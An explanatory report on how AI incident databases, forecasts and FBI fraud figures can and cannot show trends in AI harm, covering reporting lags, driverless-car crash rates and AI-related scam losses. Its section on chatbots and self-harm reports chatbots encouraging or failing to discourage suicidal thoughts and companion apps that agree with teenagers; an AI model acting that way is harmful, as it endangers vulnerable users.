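Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. The experts scored 0.31, so their weighted disagreement was about 69% of what chance would produce.

The experts then discussed their ratings and settled on joint ones. Several language models agreed with these joint ratings at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other. This suggests that a model can replace a human rater, but the experts' initial agreement was low, and a joint rating is probably easier to match than one person's first opinion.

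Users of the tracker's online chart can sort each year's incidents by their highest score in any category. Even a perfect version of the chart would not show what share of incidents is mid-severity, because an incident's highest score may be for toxic content or loss of privacy, and Mylius does not treat the same score as equally bad in every category.

The incident titles give a cruder but more direct picture. Of the first 122 incidents in Atherton's list for May to July, seven have titles that include a sum of money, ranging from about $2,000 to $75 million, with a median of £140,000. Only the largest sum, the proceeds of scam networks linked to one AI-powered platform, reaches the mid-severity band, which begins at tens of millions of dollars. Several other incidents involve deaths, including a US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played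 a part.

Most of the remaining incidents involve things such as fake nude pictures of school students, invented citations in court filings and deepfakes of politicians. These can badly harm the people involved, but few would count as mid-severity. Mid-severity events probably make up less than a tenth of the list, unless one counts every election deepfake as a disruption of public information. An accurate forecast of AIID's total would therefore be of little help in estimating how many mid-severity harms to expect.

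### A year's count keeps growing

Incidents enter AIID after they happen, sometimes years after. The same 122 entries show how long this reporting lag can be:

| Date of the incident | Entries |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 41 |
| January to April 2026 | 31 |
| 2025 | 37 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 10 |
| No date given | 3 |

Only a third of the incidents happened in the same three months that they were added to the database. The 37 from 2025 would raise Stanford HAI's count of 362 incidents for that year by about a tenth. Stanford HAI notes that AIID's totals keep changing, even for past years.

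The comparison between 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025 is fairer than the late entries might suggest. Stanford's previous report had already given 233 for 2024, so both counts seem to date from soon after the year they describe, before most late entries arrived. Comparing an updated count for 2024 with an early one for 2025 would understate the growth. A forecasting question should therefore specify which publication's count it uses, such as the 2026 count in the *AI Index Report 2027*.

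The count also depends on what the editors choose to investigate. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, then searched back through the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

The pace of additions has recently picked up. Atherton listed 108 new incidents for the three months to January 2026 and 109 in the next roundup, and the count then rose to 148. It is unclear how much of that rise came from more harm and how much from more research.

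### A forecast of a 6- to 11-fold rise

In 2025 the winning team at an AI forecasting hackathon used AIID's records to predict that yearly incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. The team published its method and tested it on past years, so its forecast is useful for judging how far such counts can be projected.

The team forecast the yearly totals with Poisson regression. This method treats each year's count as a random draw around an expected number, and in its simplest form the expected number follows

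log(expected count) = *a* + *b* × year.

Adding a constant to the logarithm of the count each year multiplies the count by a constant factor, so the method produces exponential growth whenever *b* is positive. The team let the slope change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb, and gave recent years more weight. Its median forecast was 302 incidents in 2025, 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, a rise of about 45% a year.

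The team used logistic regression to divide the totals among seven types of risk, giving each type a probability so that the probabilities add up to 100%. It gave extra weight to types whose share had recently surged. For later years, it pulled the shares towards both their historical average and an equal split.

The largest forecast increase was in malicious use, from 83 incidents in 2024 to 691 in 2030. Some of the forecasts for smaller categories are strange. For example, socioeconomic and environmental harms had 5 incidents in 2023 and 4 in 2024, but the forecast for 2025 was 20. Nothing in those two years suggests such a jump, so the pull towards equal shares may well have caused it. The team also set the software so that no category could decline over the forecast period, which means the finding that every type of risk will keep rising is partly an assumption.

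A Poisson distribution would give much too narrow a range around each forecast, because incidents arrive in AIID in clumps, as they did from Kosovo. With a mean of 302, its standard deviation would be √302, or about 17, and 90% of outcomes would fall between roughly 273 and 331. To get a more realistic range, the team simulated many possible futures, varying the model's parameters, the growth rate and the shares, and allowed more variation than a Poisson distribution would. The middle 90% of the simulated totals for 2030 ran from about 1,250 to 2,500.

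The team tested the model by training it only on earlier years and using it to predict incident counts for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The predictions were all too low, at 91 against an actual 98, 120 against 149, and 204 against 215. The model's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years. The rule was closer in both 2022 and 2023, but its average error was higher because it predicted only 160 incidents for 2024.

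All three actual counts fell inside the model's 90% ranges. But the team had widened the ranges until they included all three counts, so this was not an independent test. Three years would also be too few to judge calibration, because even perfectly calibrated ranges would have a 27% chance of missing at least one count.

#### Comparing the forecast with 2025

The team's paper gives 215 as the count for 2025 after adjusting for the unfinished year, but this is probably a mislabelled 2024 figure. The paper's table and backtest both give 215 as the total for 2024, and the table gives 302 for 2025. Stanford's later figure of 362 is 68% higher than 215, but if the 215 is mislabelled, that difference overstates the error in the paper's 2025 estimate.

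The mistake affects the headline. A range of 1,250 to 2,500 is about 6 to 11 times 215, but only about 4 to 8 times 302. The predicted 6- to 11-fold rise would therefore take six years, from 2024 to 2030, not the five the team described.

The fair comparison is between the team's forecast of 302 incidents and Stanford's count of 362, although the two don't cover quite the same incidents. For 2024, Stanford reported 233 incidents and the team counted 215, even though the team used a later copy of the database, which should have contained more. The team's count was probably lower because it kept only incidents that also had a risk label from MIT. Scaling the forecast up by 233/215 gives about 327. Stanford's count was about 11% higher than that, which is a respectable result for a one-year forecast.

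The gap will grow as more incidents from 2025 enter the database. The team scaled up the partial count for the unfinished year, based on the share of the annual total that past years had usually reached by the same month. This fills in the missing months but, as the team acknowledged, does not fully correct for incidents that enter the database late.

A better correction would use AIID's old weekly snapshots, as the team suggested, to measure how much a year's count usually grows after its first publication. If counts usually grew by 25%, for example, the count of 362 would eventually reach about 450. Epidemiologists use similar methods to estimate current infections from delayed reports. According to TIME, Mylius is helping to develop a framework for AI incidents that borrows from disease surveillance.

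Extrapolating to 2030 is much riskier than predicting one year ahead, because an error in the growth rate compounds. Starting from 302 incidents, growth of 35% a year leads to about 1,350 in 2030, and growth of 55% leads to about 2,700. The assumed growth rate already matters for 2026. The team's median is 438, but Stanford's count will reach about 560 if it rises by 55%, as it did in 2025.

Exponential growth in the count may also be limited by how many incidents AIID's editors can process. To record 2,500 incidents a year, they would have to process almost seven a day, about four times as many as they did from May to July 2026. The hackathon team noted that a single person had compiled half of the database's reports. Unless AIID finds more editors or automates the work, its count could level off while harms keep increasing. Automation could also make the count jump in a year when harms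 had barely changed.

### A question about healthcare incidents

The OECD's monitor avoids the shortage of editors, and forecasters have used it to settle questions. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the drug company Roche asked how many healthcare entries the monitor would show for February to May 2026 (*How many total AI incidents and hazards involving the "Healthcare, drugs, and*, 2026). The question listed the totals for the same four months as 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025.

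On 11 February, the day the question opened, the crowd's forecast was:

| Total for February to May 2026 | Change from 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | Down 28% or more | 0% |
| 75 to 104 | Down 27% to up 1% | 7% |
| 105 to 134 | Up 2% to 30% | 72.5% |
| 135 to 164 | Up 31% to 59% | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | Up 60% or more | 2% |

The total had risen by 75% between 2024 and 2025, and another rise of that size would have brought it to 180. The crowd gave the bracket containing 180 only a 2% chance, though these first-day figures may rest on only a few forecasters.

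The forecasters may have favoured this bracket because they looked at individual months. The total for May 2025 was 32, and four months at that level would come to 128, which falls within it. There was also good reason to distrust the 75% rise. In November 2024 the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for classifying stories. It has been relabelling earlier entries with the new method, but unless it had already finished those for early 2024, the figures of 59 and 103 were produced by different methods.

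However, the monitor's count for all industries had just reached its January peak of 435. A forecaster who took that peak as the start of a new trend could reasonably have given the top two brackets a combined probability of more than 20.5%.

The total would measure news coverage more directly than harm. Diagnostic software could misread the scans of a thousand patients without changing the count if no journalist found out. Because the question includes hazards, a health minister's warning that medical chatbots might one day mislead patients could add one to the count. A forecaster could therefore do well on the question by following the volume of AI news, without any knowledge of medicine.

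That might be enough for Roche if it wanted to forecast bad publicity. A forecast of harm to patients could be improved simply by excluding hazards, as Stanford HAI did when it took its monthly figures from the monitor. The remaining count would still miss any incident that journalists miss. Only reports required by law could begin to fill that gap.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD is open about the monitor's dependence on the media, and its analysts study the entries as a record of coverage. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes make up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

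A theme's incident count can rise even as its share of entries falls. If the share drops from 10% to 7% while total entries double from 1,000 to 2,000, the count rises from 100 to 140. One spectacular case can also raise a theme's share for months without any change in how often such harms occur. Someone forecasting a theme's count needs to predict both its share and the total.

In January 2026, OECD researchers reported that the total number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related news events had stayed stable. That share has fallen, according to the monitor's current front page. So AI news overall has grown at least as fast as news about AI harms.

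This makes the OECD's count easier to forecast. Its methodology page gives two figures, about 10 and about 30, for the number of incidents and hazards found each day among roughly 1,000 AI events, a share of 1% to 3%. If that share holds steady, a forecaster can predict the volume of AI news and multiply it by the share. A year with twice as much AI news would then bring about twice as many entries, even if AI had become no more dangerous to use.

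## Does a rising incident count mean a rising risk?

A count of recorded incidents can rise because people use AI more, because each use has become more dangerous, or because a larger share of the harm gets recorded. The three factors multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless taxis make 10 million trips in a year and injure someone on 10 trips in every million. They cause 100 injuries, and a database that records a fifth of them gains 20 incidents. The next year the taxis make 40 million trips, the injury rate halves to 5 per million, and growing press interest raises the recorded share to 30%. The taxis now cause 200 injuries, and the database gains 60 incidents. The incident count has tripled and injuries have doubled, but the risk per trip has halved.

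"Risk" could mean the number of injuries per trip, which matters to a passenger deciding whether to get in, or the total number of injuries, which an insurer needs to plan for next year. The recorded incident count is a poor guide to both.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through before a database records it. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and pass that record to a person who reports it. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and decide that it falls within scope. If 70% of the harms reaching each stage got through it, the database would record 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of all harms. At 75%, it would record about 18%, and the count would rise by half without any increase in harm.

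### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the factors by estimating total harm and total exposure in each of two periods. If harm has grown faster than exposure, each use has become more harmful. They begin with a question written to their SORT template, then use the best evidence they can find from four tiers:

1. Direct measurement, from an authoritative source such as crash reports that companies must file.
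2. Proxies, where the analyst combines several partial sources into one estimate.
3. Expert judgement, where specialists give a plausible range.
4. Abstention, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

Analysts should not try to judge whether wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition are rising. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven US federal agencies ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches between 2018 and April 2023, but state and local police carry out most searches, and nobody keeps a full count of theirs. The true number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between the number of documented cases and the number of searches, so Mengesha and colleagues call the trend unclassifiable.

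When the evidence is good enough, the two trends place a harm in one of four classes:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

These labels indicate the direction of change, not the size of the harm. A "mitigating" harm can be very large, and its total can still grow if use increases faster than each use becomes safer.

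All four estimates (harm and exposure in each period) are uncertain, so the analyst gives each one an uncertainty factor, *u*. If the estimate is 1,000 and *u* is 2, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 500 and 2,000. The true value has a log-normal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is the analyst's estimate, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(*u*)/1.96. A log-normal distribution suits quantities that cannot be negative and that people tend to misjudge by multiples.

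A program then draws thousands of random values for the four quantities and calculates two changes for each draw:

change in exposure = ln(E₂/E₁)

change in harm per use = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

The program classifies each draw by the signs of the two changes. If either change is within 0.05 of zero (a change of about 5%), the draw is unclassifiable. The program uses incident databases only to set a minimum. If a database has recorded 12 matching harms, the program excludes values below 12, because the true total cannot be lower. This minimum rarely matters, because the databases record only a small share of most harms.

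The published percentages include one more adjustment. For each change, the program takes the absolute difference between the share of draws in which it is clearly positive and the share in which it is clearly negative. It multiplies the two differences to get the total percentage split among the four classes, and labels the rest "unclassifiable". Suppose exposure rises in every draw, while harm per use falls in 80% of draws and rises in 20%. The differences are 100% and 60%, so the four classes share 60%, and the result is 48% mitigating, 12% escalating and 40% unclassifiable.

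There is no formal rule for choosing *u*. The percentages therefore look more precise than the judgements behind them.

### Driverless cars

US companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to the federal road safety regulator. Its records show 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most with only property damage. The count almost doubled, but that alone doesn't show that driverless cars became more dangerous.

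Mileage is harder to establish because nobody publishes calendar-year totals. An industry association estimated that driverless cars had covered 70 million miles in all by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Mengesha and colleagues interpolated between such estimates to get about 57 million miles for 2024. For 2025, they started from Waymo, the largest operator, which had driven roughly 170 million miles by December. They assumed that Waymo accounted for about 58% of all driverless miles, which gives an industry total of around 300 million, 187 million of them in 2025.

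That is about 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. With uncertainty factors of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles, the result was 91% mitigating, 6.9% unclassifiable and 2.1% escalating.

The weakest number here is the 58% estimate of Waymo's share of miles. It is the average of Waymo's share of miles as of May 2025 (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using the second figure assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which would itself need to be tested. But the estimated crash rate falls from 2024 to 2025 whichever figure is used. A share of 68% gives about 7.5 crashes per million miles in 2025, and a share of 49% gives about 4.4. If the 2024 estimate is right, the rate fell unless Waymo drove at least about 77% of all miles.

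The comparison is also valid only if companies reported the same share of crashes in both years and the miles were equally difficult to drive. If fleets moved onto easier roads, the rate would fall even without better driving. Some crashes may also appear more than once, since several companies can report the same one.

A forecaster can multiply projected mileage by the projected crash rate. If mileage doubled to 374 million miles and the rate fell to 4 crashes per million miles, there would be about 1,500 crashes, almost 50% more than in 2025. Someone who extrapolated only the falling rate would miss the increase. Mengesha and colleagues point out that more driverless-car crashes wouldn't necessarily make the roads more dangerous, because driverless cars also replace human drivers who crash.

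### Chatbots and self-harm

No regulator collects reports of chatbots mishandling conversations about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many US conversations a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They count each such conversation as a harm, whether or not it leads to an injury.

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to all US chatbot users. They estimated that weekly users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, which gave about 4 million at-risk conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

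OpenAI also published ratings of how well its models responded in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues used these ratings to estimate that ChatGPT's default model failed about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applied to every chatbot, those rates imply 2.4 million failed conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of failures rose by two thirds, while the average failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

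With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the result was 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. About 82% of the draws come out as mitigating and 14% as escalating, and the adjustment for uncertain direction then lowers the 82% to 58.6%. The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, though it is easy to misread that way.

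A more serious problem is that the program draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. If they had overestimated the number of users by 50%, the harm and exposure figures would both be too high by the same proportion, and the failure rate would not change. The claim that each conversation became safer therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's ratings of its own models.

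Those ratings may not apply to other chatbots. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, and Google had released no comparable figures by May 2026. But even if ChatGPT had only 60% of use throughout 2025 and every other chatbot kept failing 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would have been about 44%, which is still lower than in 2024.

The ratings are a bigger worry. Models can get worse over long conversations, and several of the suicides reported in the press followed thousands of messages. Most of the best-known cases also involve teenagers. Many teenagers use companion apps, whose characters tend to agree with them. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so the risk on them could rise sharply without changing the average much.

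The counts from news databases are very different. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search AIID and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model also estimated how many harms the entries described, which rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025 because two of the 2025 entries covered widespread problems instead of single cases. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight to 77. After they removed duplicates and general stories, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Depending on the count used, the rise was threefold, sixfold, tenfold or several-thousandfold, although the harm itself probably grew about 1.7-fold.

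### Testing news counts against compulsory reports

Neither of these estimates uses news counts to measure harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such counts alone could reveal a trend. It shares several authors with Mengesha and colleagues' paper, including Sean McGregor, who started AIID.

Public health agencies often have to act before they have reliable case numbers, so they describe an epidemic by its phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI harm:

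1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, with no effective controls
4. endemic and unmitigated, meaning that the harm persists at a high level
5. endemic and mitigated
6. rare and mitigated

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. Each phase is meant to suggest a response, from watching for early signs to audits and compulsory reporting.

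The test used 75 driverless-car incidents that AIID had recorded between July 2014 and February 2025. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days, but the fitted model implies a median of only about 17 days. A few incidents that were reported years later pulled up the mean.

Abraham and colleagues compared this record with one from California, which requires companies that test driverless cars on its public roads to report collisions within ten days and disclose their mileage every year. They then used the level and recent trend of each series to assign every month to a phase.

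The two series landed in the same phase in 15.3% of the 85 months compared. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a simpler relative of the measure used for severity ratings, is therefore

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

or barely better than chance. The monthly counts had a correlation of just 0.123. Shifting one series by two months raised it to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

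The test is somewhat harsh, because the two series could not have matched in 54% of the months. AIID had no incidents in those months, which Abraham and colleagues assigned to "no evidenced occurrence", while companies in California reported at least one collision every month. If we leave those months out, the phases match in 13 of the remaining 39 (33%), compared with roughly 21% by chance. That would raise kappa to about 0.15, which is still poor.

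The two records also cover different things. For example, AIID's 75 incidents include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which would not appear in a collision report.

Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, provides stronger evidence. In October 2023 one of its taxis struck a pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in California fell from six to eight a month to almost none. Yet AIID's incident count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, as press coverage surged. The increase was not statistically significant, but someone relying on AIID's count could not have told that one of the largest fleets had stopped operating.

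Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same data by reading the reports. They used the locations and companies involved to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk mostly follows mileage, but this is much of what the analysis is supposed to discover. They also knew how events had turned out. In a fairer test, experts who had not seen California's figures would identify the phases as the news reports came in.

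### A break in the deepfake record

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's reports, so Abraham and colleagues built their own measure of exposure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can "star" a project to bookmark it or show approval. The measure adds up the stars for eight popular deepfake projects, with each star losing half its weight every two years. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches for "deepfake".

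Abraham and colleagues applied this method to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero until 2023, but the adjusted signal jumped in March 2022 and was higher on average for the remaining 43 months. They conclude that deepfake harm had become endemic. The result held when they changed the half-life of a star and several other settings.

All those checks still rely on stars, a weak measure of exposure. Stars include a student who bookmarks a project and never runs it, but omit a scam gang that pays for a commercial face-swapping service, however many people see its videos. Abraham and colleagues also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure can grow no more than tenfold over the period, even if the use of deepfakes grew a thousandfold.

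Another problem is that "excess risk" does not measure harm per deepfake. The paper defines it as the logarithm of the ratio of actual incidents to the number its model expected. The model includes a curve fitted to growth over time, so if deepfakes became steadily more harmful, it would count much of the increase as expected. Excess risk can still show when incidents departed from a smooth trend.

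The date of the jump also depends on how many periods the algorithm divides the record into. Abraham and colleagues prefer three, because that number came up across the widest range of settings. With five, the jump moves to January 2023, and the last eight months, from February to September 2025, fall almost to the long-run average, even though they had the highest incident count of any period, at 13.2 a month. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a real decline in risk or just a growing number of stars. Something clearly changed in 2022 or 2023, as the raw count suggests, but the evidence that risk has stayed high since then is much weaker.

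### When do biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues respond to worries about poor data by arguing that stable biases cancel out when one period is compared with another. If a database records the same share of harms in both years, say 5%, and recorded incidents double, then harms have doubled too, even if nobody knows what the share is.

This defence works well for sources with fixed rules but poorly for AIID, where the share has probably changed a lot. In February 2025 Atherton wrote that the editors had processed much of their initial backlog by around November 2024 and could keep up more easily with new reports. That change falls between the two years in Stanford's comparison, which showed a 55% rise in incidents from 2024 to 2025. Suppose that when Stanford counted, the database held 60% of the entries it would eventually have for 2024 and 75% of those for 2025. Faster processing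 alone would then raise the count by 25%, and the remaining growth would be about 24%.

Editors also change where they look, and the search of Kosovo's press was one example. In another, between February and April 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of news sources in the Balkans and the rest of southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scams added in those months came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and many dated from 2023 or 2024. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports to AIID, while most contributors had submitted one. With so few regular contributors, one person's choice of topic can change a type of harm's share of the recorded incidents.

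The OECD's monitor can also count stories about a trend as incidents. In April 2026 it added an entry, OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), about the worldwide growth of such crimes. In July it added another with the same title, this time citing $893 million in US losses. News that AI fraud is increasing can therefore raise the incident count, whether or not the news is right.

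Readers can easily mistake a list of incidents for a measurement of how common they are. On 2 February 2026, Atherton published a blog post rounding up 108 new AIID entries, with a section headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". The post described recurring types of scam but did not estimate how common they were or how many people encountered them. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran a headline saying that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) repeated the label on 9 February. The 108 entries, which editors had gathered from the news, could not establish that claim, though it may well be true. Coverage like this may also make journalists and victims more likely to report deepfakes, which would again raise their share of recorded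 incidents.

One way to judge a trend is to ask how much the share of incidents recorded would have had to change to produce it. For the true crash rate of driverless cars to have stayed the same, companies would have had to report a share of their crashes about 42% smaller in 2025, which is hard to believe when the law requires them to report. For AIID, a 55% increase in the recorded share would explain the entire rise between 2024 and 2025. Faster processing and wider searches could plausibly account for a good part of that increase.

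This check deals only with reporting. For deliberate harms, the lack of data on exposure is often a larger problem, because failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore could not classify deepfake investment scams or AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, even though both were probably becoming more common.

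## How much fraud involves AI, and how can future losses be forecast?

Most American forecasts of AI-enabled fraud start from the figures of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which has collected complaints since 2000. IC3 adds up the money that victims say they lost, since nobody counts scam attempts.

### How the FBI builds its figures

Victims of online crime use a form on IC3's website to report what happened and how much money they lost. Analysts review complaints where they see fit, assign a crime type and adjust the loss. A complaint can have only one crime type, such as "investment" or "extortion", so the same loss does not appear under two types. It can also have a descriptor, such as "cryptocurrency" or "AI related", which can apply to complaints of different crime types. Some people complain more than once. The analysts remove duplicate losses as far as they can,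 but the count of complaints may still include duplicates.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.877 billion in losses from 1,008,597 complaints. Losses were 26% higher than in 2024. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the total, or 85%, and the rest came from crimes such as data breaches.

IC3's total is a fairly good record of the money people reported handing to criminals, but a poor measure of disruption. A ransomware attack that closed a hospital for a week could add nothing to it. Ransomware accounts for only $32 million of the total because IC3 leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some companies report no loss at all.

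Changes in how people report crimes, or in how analysts classify them, can also look like changes in crime. People aged 60 and over filed 2,856 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. These crimes are unlikely to have become about 17 times as common in two years. Phishing complaints involve little money, so the jump barely affected total losses.

### What the AI figure counts

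The new AI category in the 2025 report covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI complaints but lost 39% of the money.

| Crime type | All losses, 2025 | Losses in AI complaints | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
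| Tech and customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The category includes any complaint that mentions AI, so it misses victims who never suspect AI was involved. Someone who lost money after watching a deepfake video may later learn that it was fake, but an accounts clerk who pays a false invoice will probably never find out whether a chatbot wrote the covering email. This may partly explain why the AI share is seven times higher for investment fraud than for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment.

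The definition can also include cases in which the criminals used no AI. If a fraudster sold shares in a fictitious AI company through hand-typed messages, the complaint would probably refer to AI. About 40% of the AI complaints do not appear under any crime type in the FBI's breakdown, so it is unclear what they were about, although they account for only about a tenth of the money lost.

The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show that, because it would be just as large if victims spotted every fake and AI played a part in only 7% of the losses.

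Asking victims directly gives better evidence. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025, and victims said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. That is more than five times the share of IC3 complaints that mention AI. Some of the difference must come from Gallup asking about AI, since people who complain to IC3 may suspect AI but not think to mention it. Gallup's respondents were also guessing, so the 12% figure could be too high or too low.

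The estimate could be much higher if it also counted scams in which the victim didn't notice the AI. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the FBI associates this kind of scam with AI-generated media. If all of these scams used AI in some way, even just to translate messages, AI would be involved in at least 35% of all reported losses. The share of losses that involve AI could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to more than a third, depending mostly on whether the estimate includes only cases where the victim noticed the AI.

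None of these figures measures the losses that AI caused. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) describes the AI complaints as "costing Americans nearly $893 million", which readers could easily take to mean that AI caused those losses. But criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency scams, using trafficked people as forced labour, and they could take much of this money without AI.

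One large case could also greatly change some of these figures. In January 2024, according to the consultancy Deloitte, an employee of a Hong Kong firm sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and colleagues. One theft of that size in the United States would have raised the 2025 figure for AI-related business email compromise by more than 80%.

### How much fraud goes unreported?

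Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. This implies about 21 victims for every complaint, which they round to 20. They multiply IC3's complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud by 20 and get about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

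The surveys behind the estimate date from 2005 to 2017, and newer surveys have produced very different results. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) collects several of them. A government survey of 51,200 adults in 2017 found that 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to the authorities. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. Those rates imply multipliers of about 7 and 4. Much of the variation comes from the wording, because "law enforcement" includes local police, and a report to them may never reach IC3.

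A bigger problem is that a multiplier for estimating the number of victims does not work for estimating the money lost. Gallup found that victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or to the federal government. For scams of $2,000 or more, the figure was 20%. Large scams account for most of the money lost, so the share of losses reported is much higher than the share of scams reported.

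Gallup's survey can be used to estimate both multipliers. It found that about 15.1 million adults lost money to scams in 2025, and that they lost about $68 billion. IC3 received 452,868 fraud complaints, with losses of $17.7 billion:

victims: 15.1 million ÷ 452,868 ≈ 33

money: $68 billion ÷ $17.7 billion ≈ 3.8

The two sources cover slightly different scams. For example, Gallup's figure includes scams that began offline, while IC3's includes losses by businesses. But the gap between 33 and 3.8 is too large for such differences to explain fully. The average fraud complaint to IC3 involves about $39,000, compared with about $4,500 per victim in Gallup's estimate.

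A multiplier of 20 is therefore believable for the number of victims and may even be too low. It is probably far too high for the amount of money lost, since multiplying IC3's fraud losses by 20 would give $354 billion, about five times Gallup's total.

Gallup's total is uncertain. Gallup asked only about each household's most costly scam, and some victims may not have known they were scammed or may not have admitted it. The $68 billion figure is also based on only about 300 people's answers. Each respondent represents almost 49,000 adults on average, so one extra person with a $100,000 loss would add nearly $5 billion unless Gallup adjusted for extreme answers. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. If those estimates are right, Gallup missed almost nine tenths of the money.

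The Consumer Federation of America uses the 14% rate, so it multiplies reported losses by 7.1. It calls the result conservative, although it acknowledges that victims may be more likely to report large losses. Its July 2026 update estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion. Gallup's results suggest that this figure is not conservative, although it also covers businesses and other crimes.

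Applying the same method to the FBI's $893 million in reported losses from AI-related fraud gives $6.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026). That figure probably overcorrects for victims who never complained, but it doesn't correct for those who complained without realising that AI was involved. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

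### Do other figures show the same rise?

A forecaster of IC3's total does not need to know the true multiplier, as long as it stays constant. A second data series can help check whether the growth is real or comes from a change in reporting.

The FTC keeps its own tally of consumer fraud, online and offline. The Consumer Federation of America gives the FTC's totals as $9 billion for 2022 and $12.5 billion for 2024, up 25% on the year before. According to Gallup, the total for 2025 was about $16 billion. The FTC's total has therefore grown by an average of about 21% a year since 2022, compared with 27% for IC3. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, gives the 2024 total as $12.8 billion, so the FTC's figures may change after publication.

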